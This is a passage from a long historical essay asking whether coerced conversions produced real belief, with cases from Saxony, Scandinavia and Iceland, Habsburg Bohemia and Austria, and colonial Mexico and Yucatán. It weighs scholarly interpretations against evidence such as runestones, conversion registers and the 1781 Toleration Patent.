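A leader called Widukind stayed away from the baptisms. In 782 he came back from exile among the Northmen and started a rebellion. The Saxons wiped out most of a Frankish force in the Süntel hills. Charlemagne arrived with another army, but Widukind had already fled. The Saxon leaders blamed him and handed over 4,500 of his followers instead. Charlemagne had them all beheaded in one day at Verden, according to De Re Militari's *The years 782 to 784 from the Revised Annals*.

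Some historians have doubted this. Karl Bauer argued that a scribe had written *decollare* (to behead) by mistake for *delocare* (to deport), as the historian Ingrid Rembold explains in *Quasi una gens* (2017). The prisoners at Verden were punished for rebellion, not for refusing baptism, but the Franks hardly separated the two. In a passage translated in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Annales regni Francorum*, the royal annalist for 795 complains that the Saxons had, as usual, broken their promise to be Christians and keep faith with the king.

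Widukind accepted baptism in 785. Charlemagne issued a law code for Saxony, the *Capitulatio de partibus Saxoniae* (translated in Medieval Sourcebook's *Capitulary for Saxony 775-790*). The code set the death penalty for hiding to avoid baptism, for cremating the dead, and for eating meat in Lent out of contempt for Christianity. A noble who failed to have his baby baptized within a year owed 120 solidi, a freeman 60, and a half-free man 30. Everyone had to give the Church a tenth of their property and labour.

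One clause spared the life of anyone who had secretly committed a capital crime if they went to a priest, confessed and did penance. The priest's word was enough, so a frightened man could save himself by repenting convincingly without meaning it. The rule about babies probably did more for later belief, because babies had no old faith to give up.

The date of the code affects how we judge it. Sanmark puts it between 782 and 785, which would mean the Saxons lived under it for several years and then revolted anyway. But Rembold reports that Yitzhak Hen and Robert Flierman prefer a date of about 794 or 795, which would make the code a response to the revolt. Nobody knows how often anyone carried out its death sentences.

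When the Saxons revolted in 792, they burned churches, killed or drove out priests, and went back to their idols. *In Search of a Pastoral Identity* (Piazza 2018) quotes a Frankish annalist who compares them to a dog returning to its vomit. Piazza concludes that forced baptism had not made them give up their old religion, which seems right for many adults. The war ended only in 804, when Charlemagne deported ten thousand people to Frankish territory, so some of the later agreement in Saxony must have come from removing people who disagreed.

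### Alcuin's objection

Alcuin, an English scholar who advised Charlemagne, thought the policy had failed because it put baptism before teaching, when Christ had told the apostles to teach people first and then baptize them. In letters translated in CCEL's *Alcuin on True Missionary Labours*, he explains that baptism involves three visible things (the priest, the body and the water) and three invisible ones (the Holy Spirit, the soul and faith), and that the visible things achieve nothing without the invisible ones. He wrote to Arno, the bishop of Salzburg, that "men may indeed be forced to the font but not to the faith." He cites Augustine for the view that faith is a matter of free will, though Augustine had later defended the use of force.

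Alcuin also complained about the tithes. He told one of the king's counsellors that the Saxons might not have fought so hard against baptism if the clergy had preached Christ's light burden as eagerly as they collected taxes and punished small offences. This claim is easier to check than his claim about faith, and it has some support. Sanmark says tithes seem to have caused the northern revolts between 792 and 804.

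Alcuin wasn't a neutral observer, however, because he was trying to influence the next mission, to the Avars of central Europe. Phelan (2010), in *Catechising the Wild*, counts more than ten surviving letters about that mission, many of which stress the failures in Saxony. An article excerpted on the blog Tea at Trianon (2016) adds that Alcuin had earlier praised Charlemagne for pressing the Saxons to convert by rewards or threats. Alcuin had therefore changed his mind in the opposite direction to Augustine, after seeing the Saxons relapse.

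A few of the first converts may have become sincere. Hessi, a chieftain, surrendered in 775 and was baptized soon afterwards. A saint's life written in Saxony about a century later says he spent his last years as a monk at Fulda. Another Saxon wrote to Charlemagne's son, Louis the Pious, that his own father and uncle had lost their property during a pagan uprising because they refused to give up Christianity. That would be a real sacrifice, but a man writing to the emperor about his family's lost property had good reason to stress their loyalty.

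### Widukind's grandchildren

In 841 many Saxons below the rank of noble rose against their lords and called themselves the Stellinga. Louis the Pious had died, and his sons were fighting over the empire. The chronicler Nithard, who opposed the eldest son, Lothar, says Lothar promised these Saxons the law their ancestors had followed when they worshipped idols. Lothar's brother Louis the German crushed the rising in 842, beheading 140 people and hanging 14, according to another chronicle.

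Historians used to treat the Stellinga uprising as a pagan revolt. Rembold thinks the accusation of paganism comes almost entirely from Lothar's enemies, according to a review of her later book, *Rembold, Conquest and Christianization* (2018). She sees the Stellinga as something like a guild. Schieffer's review, *Ingrid Rembold, Conquest and Christianization*, summarises her view that its members wanted the old courts back and did not want to leave Christianity.

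A Saxon who was ten when Widukind accepted baptism would have been 66 in 841, so most of the rebels could have known the old religion only from their elders. If they did want it back, their families had kept it going under the threat of execution. But if Rembold is right, the revolt shows that Saxons still resented how the conquest had changed their law, and is no evidence about their religion.

Meanwhile, noble families were spending heavily on the Church. In 851, Widukind's grandson Waltbert brought the relics of St Alexander from Rome to Wildeshausen, an event discussed in a study that Piazza cites. People hoped that relics, the bodies or belongings of saints, would work miracles. Waltbert's son later became bishop of Verden, where Charlemagne had ordered the mass execution.

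Other families founded monasteries, including many for women. Schieffer says this may be partly because Saxon law let noblewomen dispose freely of what they inherited. Rembold notes that both nobles and bishops could benefit from these monasteries materially as well as spiritually. Waltbert, for example, arranged for his descendants to run the church at Wildeshausen. Giving land to a monastery was therefore a smaller sacrifice than it seems, but none of these families had to bring a saint's relics from Rome to avoid punishment.

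The *Heliand*, a poem of nearly 6,000 lines from the first half or middle of the ninth century, retells the Gospels in Old Saxon and in the verse form of heroic poetry, with Christ as a lord and the disciples as his warriors. It is a striking sign of how far Christianity had become Saxon, and its mixture of Christian and Saxon traditions fits Kelman's description of internalized views. But scholars disagree about whether the poet wrote for recent converts, nobles, or monks and nuns, so we can't tell whether farmers heard it.

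Rembold rejects the common assumption that paganism survived widely in ninth-century Saxony. She finds few accusations of it, and each served some purpose, such as discrediting a rival or demonstrating a saint's power. Clergy who criticised the Saxons treated them as bad Christians. She admits that writers who called the Saxons Christian had motives too. Still, clergy looking for faults would probably have mentioned pagan sacrifices if they had known of many.

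By the tenth century, Saxons were imposing Christianity on others. In 948 Otto I, whose mother was said to descend from Widukind, founded bishoprics for the conquered Slavs at Brandenburg and Havelberg. The Slavs destroyed both when they revolted in 983, much as the Saxons had burned the churches in Saxony two centuries earlier.

Saxon writers also changed the story of their conversion. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard had described a long war that ended when the Saxons accepted the king's terms. Around 890 an anonymous Saxon poet stressed the equality of the two peoples more and imagined Charlemagne leading the Saxons to heaven as their apostle. In the 960s the monk Widukind of Corvey wrote that the Franks and Saxons had been friends and allies even before the Christian faith made them brothers. The two Saxons sound like sincere Christians, but they wrote more than a century after 776 and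 are poor evidence of what people felt at the Lippe that year.

### Norway's two Olafs

Sanmark places Norway's conversion near Saxony's on a scale of forcefulness, but thinks it was less harsh. Norway's kings Olaf Tryggvason (ruled 995–1000) and Olaf Haraldsson (ruled 1015–1028) were Norwegians who had become Christians abroad. The best-known stories about them come from the Icelander Snorri Sturluson, who wrote around 1230. In one, Olaf Tryggvason has a bowl of hot coals put on the belly of a man who refuses baptism. In another, he has a snake driven down a man's throat.

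Nobody can confirm these tortures, but some evidence of pressure is much older. Hallfred Ottarsson, Olaf Tryggvason's own poet, composed verses about giving up the gods, in which he says he finds it hard to hate Odin, whose rule had suited him, but the king has banned sacrifices and he is forced to pray to Christ. The verses survive only in later sagas, but their strict metre made them hard to change, and many scholars accept them as his. If they are right, the verses are a rare record of a convert admitting that he did not yet fully share his patron's religion.

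Olaf Haraldsson and his English bishop, Grimkell, introduced church laws at an assembly at Moster in about 1024. Laws of this kind required people to fast, keep Sundays free of work, have their children baptized and bury their dead in churchyards. Olaf died in 1030 fighting other Norwegians, and a year later Grimkell declared him a saint. A poem from about 1032 describes people seeking cures at his shrine. The poet was working for the new Danish ruler, who may have wanted the saint's support, but he could hardly have invented the cult, because his audience would have known.

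Haakon the Good, who grew up at the English court and ruled Norway in the mid-tenth century, tried to convert the country before the two Olafs did. He brought in priests but gave way when the farmers resisted. According to Brandywine Books' *Anders Winroth on the conversion of Scandinavia*, the church historian Fridtjof Birkeli argued that Haakon's peaceful approach worked at least as well in the long run as the Olafs' violence. The earliest Christian graves on the island of Veøy have been radiocarbon dated to around Haakon's time, which supports Birkeli to some extent. But this evidence can't show how Norway would have developed if the Olafs had also relied on persuasion.

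### A night under a cloak

Iceland had no king, so its people decided to adopt Christianity at the Althing, their yearly assembly, in 999 or 1000. The priest Ari Thorgilsson wrote the main account in the 1120s or early 1130s. One of his informants remembered being baptized at age three, the year before the decision.

Olaf Tryggvason had sent a missionary to Iceland, who killed two or three men for mocking him and came home to report failure. Olaf then threatened to maim or kill the Icelanders in Norway. Two Icelandic chieftains calmed him by promising to try again to convert the island. At the Althing, Christians and pagans each declared that they would no longer share a law with the other. Both sides accepted the judgment of the lawspeaker, Thorgeir, who was a pagan. According to Ari, Thorgeir lay under his cloak for the rest of that day and all night, then told them that if they divided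 the law, they would divide the peace.

Thorgeir ruled that all Icelanders must accept baptism. They could still eat horsemeat, abandon unwanted infants, and sacrifice to the old gods in private, though they would face outlawry if witnesses to a sacrifice came forward. The Icelanders dropped these exceptions within a few years. Thorgeir's compromise explicitly required only that people profess Christianity, and it gave those who hadn't changed their minds terms they could accept while their children grew up as Christians.

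It also left Icelanders largely in charge of their own church. Isleif, the son of one of the chieftains who had promised Olaf to try again, became their first bishop in 1056. He had studied at Herford, a monastery for women in Saxony. Isleif's son Gizur succeeded him and in 1097 persuaded the Icelanders to pay tithes. Ari says they agreed because they loved Gizur. It must have helped that the chieftains who owned churches kept part of the money, but the contrast with the Saxon revolts is still remarkable.

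### Graves, stones and churches

Ari was a priest and Snorri wrote two centuries after the events, so archaeology is a useful check on their accounts. In Skagafjörður, in northern Iceland, excavators have found small churchyards on individual farms, with many graves under ash from an eruption in 1104. Burials with horses and weapons largely stop around 1000. Households that nobody could easily supervise were burying their dead as Christians within a generation or so of the Althing's decision.

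At Mære, in central Norway, gold-foil figures from an older cult site lay beneath the medieval church. They show that Christians took over the site, but not whether the local people wanted them to. Graves are also limited evidence of what the dead believed, because the living buried them, and where the law required burial in a churchyard, a Christian grave may show only that the living obeyed it.

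Runestones are better evidence of conviction, because people paid for them and chose the words. In the Swedish province of Uppland, families put up well over a thousand, mostly in the eleventh century, and many carry a cross or ask God to help a dead relative's soul. A few commemorate men who died in the white clothes of the newly baptized. No king in Uppland could force people to carve prayers. But a landowner named Jarlabanke announced on several stones that he had built a causeway for his soul and that he alone owned all of Täby, so piety wasn't his only motive. Norway, where the kings used more force, has far fewer runestones, so the best evidence of voluntary devotion comes from a place with relatively little coercion.

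### Force or self-interest?

In *The Conversion of Scandinavia*, Winroth (2012) argues that Scandinavians converted because it served their chieftains' political, economic and cultural interests. A chieftain kept his warriors loyal with valuable gifts, according to a review of the book in Catholic Books Review. Christianity gave him something else to offer them, and it gave him powerful friends abroad. Winroth thinks the chieftains' needs mattered more than the missionaries' powers of persuasion.

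This convincingly explains why a chieftain would accept baptism, but it doesn't explain why anyone would believe. A chieftain who converted for silver was complying, like Pope Gregory's tenants. Sanmark argues that in most places leading families more or less imposed Christianity on everyone else, so the line between forced and voluntary conversion is less sharp than it seems. A farmer whose lord had freely chosen Christianity could still lose that lord's protection by refusing to convert.

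The conquest of Saxony clearly helped Christianity by killing or removing its opponents and bringing in clergy. But according to the 2018 review, Rembold demolishes the idea that Charlemagne's wars simply imposed Christianity from above, because churches and monasteries depended heavily on local support. The Church may have needed force to become established in Saxony and then lasted because local families supported it.

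Iceland and Sweden became Christian without a massacre like the one at Verden, so violence on that scale probably wasn't necessary. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because by 1000 the Scandinavians had Christian trading partners and neighbours on most sides, including the Saxons, and could accept the religion without accepting a foreign king.

The public changes can be dated fairly well:

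| Place | Public acceptance | Later sign of commitment | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | Widukind's baptism, 785 | His grandson fetches relics from Rome, 851 | 66 |
| Norway | Olaf Tryggvason takes power, 995 | Poem about cures at St Olaf's shrine, about 1032 | 37 |
| Iceland | The Althing's decision, about 1000 | First Icelandic bishop, 1056 | 56 |
| Iceland | The Althing's decision, about 1000 | Tithes without a revolt, 1097 | 97 |

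These dates show when leading families, or in Norway pilgrims, acted like committed Christians. By then, most of the adults who first accepted baptism in Saxony and Iceland were dead, but many in Norway were still alive. We can't tell what share of ordinary people believed at any of these dates, or whether someone like Hallfred ever stopped missing Odin.

Private pagan worship was also easy to miss. Around 1019 the Christian poet Sigvat Thordarson was travelling through what is now Sweden and asked for a bed at a farm. In his verses about the journey, a woman turns him away because the household is sacrificing to the elves and she fears Odin's anger.

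## How did Bohemia and Austria become Catholic?

Officials of the Habsburgs, the Catholic dynasty that ruled Bohemia and Austria, listed who had been to confession, who had converted and who had refused. This is better evidence than historians have for Saxon farmers, whose beliefs they have to infer from saints' lives and graves. In 1781, after about 160 years of compulsion, Emperor Joseph II allowed Protestants to register. Fewer than one person in fifty did so in Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia, where most people had once belonged to non-Catholic churches.

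### Before the Battle of White Mountain

Bohemia had been at odds with Rome since the early fifteenth century, when followers of the preacher Jan Hus broke away. Most of their heirs were Utraquists, who gave ordinary churchgoers wine as well as bread at communion. By 1600 many had moved close to Lutheranism. The kingdom also had the smaller Bohemian Brethren, Lutherans, some Calvinists and a Catholic minority. A royal charter of 1609, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Bohemian Religious Peace*, gave the non-Catholics freedom of worship and control of Prague's university. It also barred lords and clergy from forcing anyone, even a peasant, to change religion.

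How far Bohemia was from Catholicism depends on how one classifies the Utraquists. AISSECO's description of Howard Louthan's 2009 book *Converting Bohemia* says that almost the whole population was non-Catholic before the Thirty Years War. Woolf (2011), reviewing the book in *Louthan, Howard. Converting Bohemia*, says more cautiously that most people would not have been taking Catholic communion in 1618. He adds that many Catholics considered the Utraquists misguided rather than heretical. To become Catholic, a conservative Utraquist may have had to give up little more than receiving wine at communion.

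Protestantism also spread quickly in Austria, where much of the population had adopted it by about 1550, according to Scheutz (2010). In Lower Austria, the province around Vienna, Protestants held about 230 of the 300 parishes in 1580. That figure comes from *Geheimprotestantismus und evangelische Kirchen in der Habsburgermonarchie und im Erzstift Salzburg* (Leeb, Scheutz and Weikl, 2009), a collection of studies on people who stayed Protestant in secret.

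### Lists, searches and soldiers

In 1618 Protestant nobles threw two of the king's governors out of a window of Prague Castle, and the next year they chose a new king. The old king, by then Emperor Ferdinand II, defeated them in 1620 at White Mountain, outside Prague. On 9 April 1624 he banned every religion except Catholicism in Bohemia, according to Radio Prague International's *April 1624*. A few days later he barred non-Catholics from practising a trade or becoming citizens in the royal towns. A new constitution in 1627 ended the freedoms of 1609. Nobles and townspeople had to convert or emigrate, while most peasants had no right to leave their lords' land.

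Some nobles converted readily, partly out of ambition, according to Woolf. Others left. One contemporary guess was that 36,000 families emigrated, which is probably too high and would still have been only about a tenth of the population, so emigration can't explain most of the change. According to My Czech Roots, the government had officials list Bohemia's inhabitants by name in 1651, with their religion and the prospects of converting them.

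Leeb and colleagues describe how officials converted the peasants of Lower Austria. In 1627 Ferdinand expelled the Protestant preachers and schoolmasters, but Protestant nobles could still worship in private, and they cut the new priests' incomes. A commission sent out in 1629–30 had no means of force and gradually stopped its work. The next one, in 1652, travelled with soldiers. Each non-Catholic had to appear before it and choose to convert, ask for time to think, or emigrate. Monks then taught the undecided for six weeks, and anyone who skipped the lessons was fined or jailed. The commissioners later returned, set new deadlines and noted what to do with each person who still refused.

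Priests reported people who missed confession at Easter, owned Protestant books or went abroad to hear Protestant sermons. Officials could search houses. In much of the monarchy, priests also gave people a slip of paper to prove they had made their Easter confession.

Proast recommended something close to this in England a few decades later, and Locke objected that officials can't check whether anyone has thought the matter over. The commission had already run into this problem. Its instructions warned that clergy sometimes wrote favourable reports for people who only claimed to be willing to convert.

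In the Waldviertel, the north-western quarter of the province, the commissioners recorded 22,224 new converts between 1652 and 1654, and 77,319 people who were already Catholic. In the quarter to the south, 7,438 of 11,801 non-Catholics had converted by 1654. These figures probably overstate the commissioners' success. The clerks entered at least one man as a convert in two parishes, some converts left the country soon afterwards, and others did not take communion, which Leeb and colleagues see as a sign of sham conversion.

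People who emigrated gave up a tenth of their property and often had to sell the rest cheaply. The estate of Pöggstall alone lost 574 people to emigration between 1650 and 1670. Many emigrants from the Waldviertel settled in Franconia, in southern Germany, where Lutheran services were legal. They still read sermons at home on Sundays, a habit they had formed when they had no church to go to. These emigrants were presumably among the most convinced Protestants.

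Resentment outlasted the commissions. In 1683, as an Ottoman army approached Vienna, the monk Balthasar Kleinschroth fled through the foothills of the Alps in ordinary clothes. Armed peasants at the roadblocks told him that priests had caused the war with their "reforming," and some threatened to shoot or hang him. He thought many of them were still Lutherans, but he wrote his account as a tale of miraculous escape, and Catholic peasants could also have hated the clergy.

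In the eighteenth century, the state was mostly dealing with people who pretended to be Catholic. Nekvapil (2012) describes secret Protestants in Bohemia and Moravia around 1750 who kept banned books, held services at home, travelled abroad to worship and sometimes emigrated. A 1725 decree by Emperor Charles VI set the death penalty for heretical preachers and for people who spread banned books. Scheutz (2014) reports that the authorities responded to secret meetings with arrests and punishments, but also with more teaching and missions.

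The prince-archbishop of neighbouring Salzburg drove out about a sixth of his subjects, mostly in 1731–32. The Habsburgs didn't want to lose so many taxpayers to other rulers. So from 1734 they deported stubborn Protestants from Upper Austria, Carinthia and Styria to Transylvania, which they also ruled and where Lutheranism was legal. They moved roughly 4,000 people over about forty years, and often kept children behind for Catholics to raise.

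### A saint of their own

The Church also had attractions. After White Mountain, Ferdinand gave Prague's university to the Jesuits, a Catholic order known for its schools. These schools charged no fees and educated many sons of nobles and townspeople. Jesuits also preached in villages, where a mission could last several days and end with a procession and mass confessions. They ran the shrine of Svatá Hora, south-west of Prague, where large crowds went to see a small statue of the Virgin Mary. Catholic hymnbooks in Czech included songs that Protestants already knew, so converts could keep singing some of their parents' songs.

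AISSECO's *Converting Bohemia* summarizes Louthan's book as arguing that Catholicism returned less through violence than through "negotiation and persuasion." According to Woolf, Louthan shows how scholars, printers, artists and church musicians reconnected Bohemia with its Catholic past before Hus. The Jesuit historian Bohuslav Balbín, for example, treated research into Bohemian history as part of reform. People who accepted his version of that history could see Catholicism as the religion of their ancestors, which the Hussites had interrupted.

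*Howard Louthan* (Čapská, 2010), another review of the book, describes how the Church's choice of saints changed. In 1627 Catholics brought the bones of St Norbert, a foreigner famous for suppressing heresy, to Prague from Magdeburg, in Germany. A century later the great new saint was a Bohemian priest, John of Nepomuk. King Wenceslas IV had him thrown into the river at Prague in 1393, supposedly because he would not reveal what the queen had told him in confession. Rome made him a saint in 1729, and his cult spread as far as Brazil, Mexico and China.

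Nepomuk suited the Church's needs well. The state was using confession to find out who was a Catholic, and he was a priest who had died rather than reveal what he had heard in confession. He also gave Czechs a Catholic martyr named Jan as an alternative to Jan Hus. But Bohemians put up his statue on bridges all over the country, which suggests real devotion, since it would be hard to order people to love a saint.

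Processions and statues are still outward behaviour. Čapská points out that Louthan studies public culture because historians can hardly find out what people believed, and she agrees with him that the pressure for uniformity produced correct practice rather than correct belief. Woolf also warns against separating persuasion from force too sharply, since troops often backed the missionaries. Even villagers who enjoyed a pilgrimage could not have chosen to hear a Lutheran preacher instead.

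### How much did the state do?

In the 1980s the German historians Wolfgang Reinhard and Heinz Schilling introduced the term "confessionalization" for changes like these across sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe. They argued that Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist churches worked with rulers to turn loosely defined populations into groups with a fixed creed, and that this made people more obedient subjects and helped build the modern state. According to Reinhard, all three churches used the same methods. They wrote clear statements of belief, appointed reliable clergy and teachers, spread their own propaganda and censored their rivals', taught the young, disciplined their members, and controlled rituals and even language. He expected education to make people internalize the new order.

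The description fits Lower Austria closely, but critics say it overstates the state's role. Heinrich Richard Schmidt, who studied Swiss villages, argued that church discipline worked only where villagers wanted it and used it for their own purposes. Marc Forster found that peasants in south-western Germany, where states were weak, themselves demanded more Masses, processions and resident priests.

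The Lower Austrian records partly support the critics. The commission of 1652 depended on local lords for its lists of subjects, and some of those lords were Protestants. It recorded 1,412 new converts in the parish of Groß Gerungs and only 28 in neighbouring Harmanschlag, a difference that Leeb and colleagues attribute mainly to who owned the land. But this is evidence of the landlords' power, and we can infer little from it about what peasants would have chosen. Legal change also came long before religious change. Scheutz says that Catholic confessionalization was formally complete in Austria once the rulers had expelled the Protestant nobles in 1627–28, a generation before the Waldviertel's 22,224 conversions.

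### Who came forward in 1781

Joseph II issued the Toleration Patent on 13 October 1781, declaring himself convinced that "all violence to conscience is harmful" (*Emperor Joseph II's Toleration Patent for the Lands of the Austrian Empire*, translated in German History in Documents and Images). Lutherans, Calvinists and Orthodox Christians could now worship privately, buy property and hold public office. Where a hundred families lived within reach of each other, they could build a house of prayer, as long as it had no tower, bells or entrance from the street. The patent therefore allows an unusually large test of what people do when coercion is reduced, though not ended.

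*Toleranční patent, jeho vznik a význam* (Bednář 1931) puts the number of Protestants who emerged in Bohemia and Moravia at about 70,000, less than 2 percent of a population of just over four million. By 1790 the number had grown to nearly 80,000. In Austria the share was highest in Carinthia, where perhaps 13,000 people registered, or 4 to 5 percent. Upper Austria had perhaps 9,000 or 10,000, about 1.5 percent, and in Styria the share was well under 1 percent. The totals are uncertain. Another common figure, about 73,000 in the first year, covers Austria as well as Bohemia and Moravia and is hard to reconcile with the others.

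These figures are probably too low. Officials in some districts did not announce the patent, including those in Prácheň, in south-western Bohemia, where nobody registered. Applicants had to tell a commission what they believed and why they were leaving the Catholic Church, and the commission asked whether they wanted to return. From the end of 1782, late applicants also needed six weeks of instruction from a Catholic priest. Bednář says some priests spread the 42 days over as much as seven years. He writes as an admirer of the Protestants, but the rule itself is not in doubt.

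Many also had reason to fear a trap. In 1777 three former Jesuits wanted to know how many secret Protestants lived in Moravian Wallachia, a hilly region of eastern Moravia, so they announced religious freedom and showed people a forged document with a seal. In the town of Vsetín, 933 people declared themselves Protestant and only 153 stayed Catholic. Between 12,000 and 15,000 came forward across the region. The government then sent in troops, drafted young men into the army and deported families to Hungary. People who remembered this might have waited a few years before declaring themselves Protestant.

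The figures may also overstate how much of the old faith had survived. According to German History in Documents and Images, conversions from Catholicism became so frequent that the authorities acted to hinder them. Some Protestants told their neighbours that the emperor was secretly a Protestant. In *Vnější označení a sebeoznačení českých nekatolíků v 18. a 19. století*, Nešpor (2002) argues that the Protestants of 1781 did not directly continue the Bohemian churches of before 1620. He thinks Protestantism had largely died out before preachers and books from exile communities in Saxony revived it in the eighteenth century.

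His best evidence is what people called themselves when they registered in 37 villages on the Litomyšl estate in eastern Bohemia.

| Date | People registering | Main names they gave their faith |
|---|---|---|
| February 1782 | 1,326 | Faith of Our Lord from Paradise (65%), faith of the old Bohemian Brethren (23%), apostolic religion (12%) |
| March 1782 | 681 | Faith of the Lamb (98%) |
| January 1783 | 1,357 | Calvinist (55%), faith of God or deist (31%) |

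Nešpor suspects that a local official supplied the name "faith of the Lamb." The villagers agreed on how to take communion, with broken bread and a cup, but they hardly agreed on what to call themselves. The deists, who rejected the Trinity, had no right to toleration. Joseph deported some of them, and in 1783 he ordered 24 strokes of the stick for anyone who claimed to be a deist, on the grounds that such people didn't understand the word.

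Bednář disagrees and sees these people as the remnant of the Hussites and the Brethren, as some historians still do. Confusion about names doesn't settle the question, because families without clergy for five generations could easily have forgotten what their church was called. If Nešpor is right, Catholicism had won over even more people than the registrations suggest, though some of them were willing to leave it when a Protestant preacher arrived.

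Bohemia and Moravia were mostly Catholic even if the registrations missed many secret Protestants. If they missed two out of three, the true Protestant share was still only about 5 percent. *Zur Durchführung des Toleranzpatentes in der Steiermark* (Desput, 1981) shows that late conversions were rare in the parts of Styria for which it gives figures. In the parish of Schladming between 1794 and 1804, two people became Protestant and two became Catholic. The six-week instruction ended in 1849 and Protestants gained legal equality in 1861, yet in 1910 they still made up only 2 to 3 percent of people in Bohemia and Moravia. By then, though, some secretly Protestant families may have become Catholic.

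As in the imaginary town of 1,000 adults, the children could account for most of this shift. Suppose 90 percent of people were non-Catholic in 1620 and there was no migration. If 47 percent of non-Catholics in each generation passed on their faith, the non-Catholic share would fall to 2 percent after five generations. If 58 percent did, it would fall to 6 percent. So the country could have become Catholic even if about half of the remaining non-Catholic families passed on their faith in each generation.

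Failing to register does not prove that someone was a devout Catholic either, since a farmer who cared little about religion would not have registered. But the great majority were no longer attached enough to Protestantism to put up with the commission's questions, and most had known no church but the Catholic one. They had inherited Catholicism as their ancestors had inherited Protestantism.

The old faith, or a revived version of it, was concentrated in a few areas. In the Czech lands it was found mainly in eastern Bohemia, the highlands between Bohemia and Moravia, Moravian Wallachia, and parts of the plain beside the Elbe. Southern and most of western Bohemia had almost no registered Protestants. In Austria, secret Protestants had held out in Carinthia, the Salzkammergut lake district of Upper Austria, and Styria's Enns valley, upper Mur valley and the area around the Schober Pass. Mountains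 made supervision harder, and many of these places lay within reach of Saxony, Silesia or Hungary, where people could find preachers and books. The Elbe plain is neither remote nor mountainous, so geography can't be the whole explanation.

In such places, Protestants often hid their faith from officials but not from their neighbors. Desput reports that the first three Protestant congregations in Styria formed without unrest, because Catholics and Protestants had lived side by side for generations and knew each other's religion. In Wallachia, people had stopped pretending even before the patent. Bednář says that when the government ordered everyone to attend memorial services for Joseph's mother, Maria Theresa, in 1780, many churches there were empty except for the sexton.

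## Did colonial Mexico and Peru convert or only conform?

Bohemian Protestants and the Jesuits who came to convert them meant roughly the same things by God, sin and confession, and both thought a person could belong to only one church. The friars who arrived in Mexico after Hernán Cortés conquered it in 1521 could not assume that the people there shared any of these ideas. Most people in central Mexico were Nahuas, who spoke Nahuatl and were used to adding a conqueror's gods to their own. Nearly all of them had accepted baptism within a generation or so, but historians still disagree about what they thought it meant.

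### The friars' conquest

In *The spiritual conquest of Mexico* (1933), the French historian Robert Ricard argued that the friars had won the country for Christianity much as the soldiers had won it for Spain. He covered 1523 to 1572, when Franciscans, Dominicans and Augustinians ran most of the missions. In his view, the friars presented Christianity as a complete break with the past, and they largely succeeded.

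The baptisms are the most famous evidence. Peter of Ghent, a Flemish friar, wrote home in 1529 that he and one companion had baptized more than 200,000 people, often 14,000 in a day. If the two men split 14,000 baptisms over twelve hours, each spent about six seconds per person. Either he was exaggerating or people had no time to learn anything during the baptism itself.

The schools are better evidence of conversion. Friars took the sons of nobles into their monasteries and taught them to read and sing, and to despise their parents' gods. Some of the boys smashed idols and informed on their relatives. In Tlaxcala in 1527, a lord killed his son Cristóbal, who had been breaking the family's images. From 1536 a college at Tlatelolco taught young nobles Latin, and some of them later helped the friars write Christian books in Nahuatl. By 1559 the three orders had about 160 houses and 800 friars.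 Nahuas had done nearly all the construction, some of it under compulsion.

Spaniards backed all of this with force. They pulled down the temples, friars had people whipped for missing Mass, and in 1539 the bishop of Mexico sent Don Carlos, a nobleman from Texcoco, to be burned for speaking against the new faith. Ricard also thought the friars' success was limited because they never trained a Nahua priesthood, which left the Church a foreign one.

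Most of this evidence comes from missionaries, many of whom later lost confidence in the numbers. *Church in Colonial Middle America* says that the Franciscans of central Mexico became disillusioned and bitter around 1540, as Ricard himself describes.

### A word for damage

Some of Ricard's critics concluded that the Nahuas complied in public but kept their old religion. In the 1570s the Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún complained that pilgrims to the Virgin's shrine at Tepeyac, outside Mexico City, called her Tonantzin, "our mother," which he said was the name of a goddess people used to worship there.

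From the 1970s other historians, many of whom read Nahuatl, offered a third account, in which Nahuas accepted Christianity but understood it in their own terms. *Bautizando el colonialismo* describes the scholarship as a pendulum that swung away from Ricard as researchers such as James Lockhart and Louise Burkhart found similarities between Nahua religion and Christianity that made it easier for people to take up the new faith.

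In *The Slippery Earth* (1989), Burkhart gives the example of the friars' word for "sin," *tlatlacolli*, which means something damaged or spoiled. A weaver who tangled her threads, a warrior who blundered in battle and hail that flattened a crop all caused *tlatlacolli*. It didn't have to be deliberate, and the trouble it brought came in this life. A Christian sin is an offence against God that a person freely chooses, and an unforgiven one may be punished after death. A Nahua could therefore confess his *tlatlacolli* to a priest and truly want to put things right without having the priest's idea of sin.

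Before the conquest, a Nahua could confess sexual offences to a priest of the goddess Tlazolteotl, usually once in a lifetime, and the penance also spared him legal punishment. After the conquest, Sahagún says, people who had committed serious crimes came to the monasteries to confess and asked the friar for a signed paper to show the authorities. They believed that confession worked, but they saw it as a way to avoid legal punishment.

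Lockhart called this kind of misunderstanding "double mistaken identity." Each side saw the other doing something familiar and assumed it had the same meaning as in their own culture. The friar thought he was hearing repentance, while the penitent thought he was paying off a penalty, so neither had any reason to ask what the other meant.

The gap may have been narrower than Burkhart's example suggests. Kirkhusmo Pharo argues in *Transfer of Moral Knowledge* that Nahuatl, and Quechua and Aymara in the Andes, had moral concepts before the Spaniards came, and that these resembled European ones in important ways despite deep religious differences. Adultery and drunkenness also counted as *tlatlacolli*, so a friar and a penitent could agree that many of the same acts were wrong while disagreeing about why. After several decades of sermons, the word's meaning must have moved closer to the friars'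 for some speakers.

### Torture in Yucatán

In May 1562 Diego de Landa, the head of the Franciscans in Yucatán, learned of idols, human bones and deer meat in a cave near the Maya town of Maní. Archaeology's *Acts of Faith* (2025) reports that people who lived nearby, all of them baptized, admitted asking the idols for rain and for help in hunting deer. Landa, who had spent 13 years as a missionary, felt betrayed.

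By July, Landa's friars had investigated 6,300 people, many of them under torture, and punished more than 4,500. At least 157 died, and dozens killed themselves. Waggish (2016), a blog that discusses the historian Inga Clendinnen's book on Landa, gives her figures as over 4,500 tortured and 158 dead. The difference between "punished" and "tortured" matters because a confession is slightly more credible if the flogging came afterwards. Unblinking Eye's *Maní* quotes Landa's explanation for the suicides, which was that people hanged themselves "out of grief, and deluded by the devil."

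On 12 July he staged a public ceremony of penance in Maní. Sixty-nine Maya leaders marched in yellow robes of shame, and assistants carried the bones of 114 dead leaders to the fire. Penitents had to smash thousands of idols, mostly pottery incense burners with the face of a god. The friars also burned 27 books.

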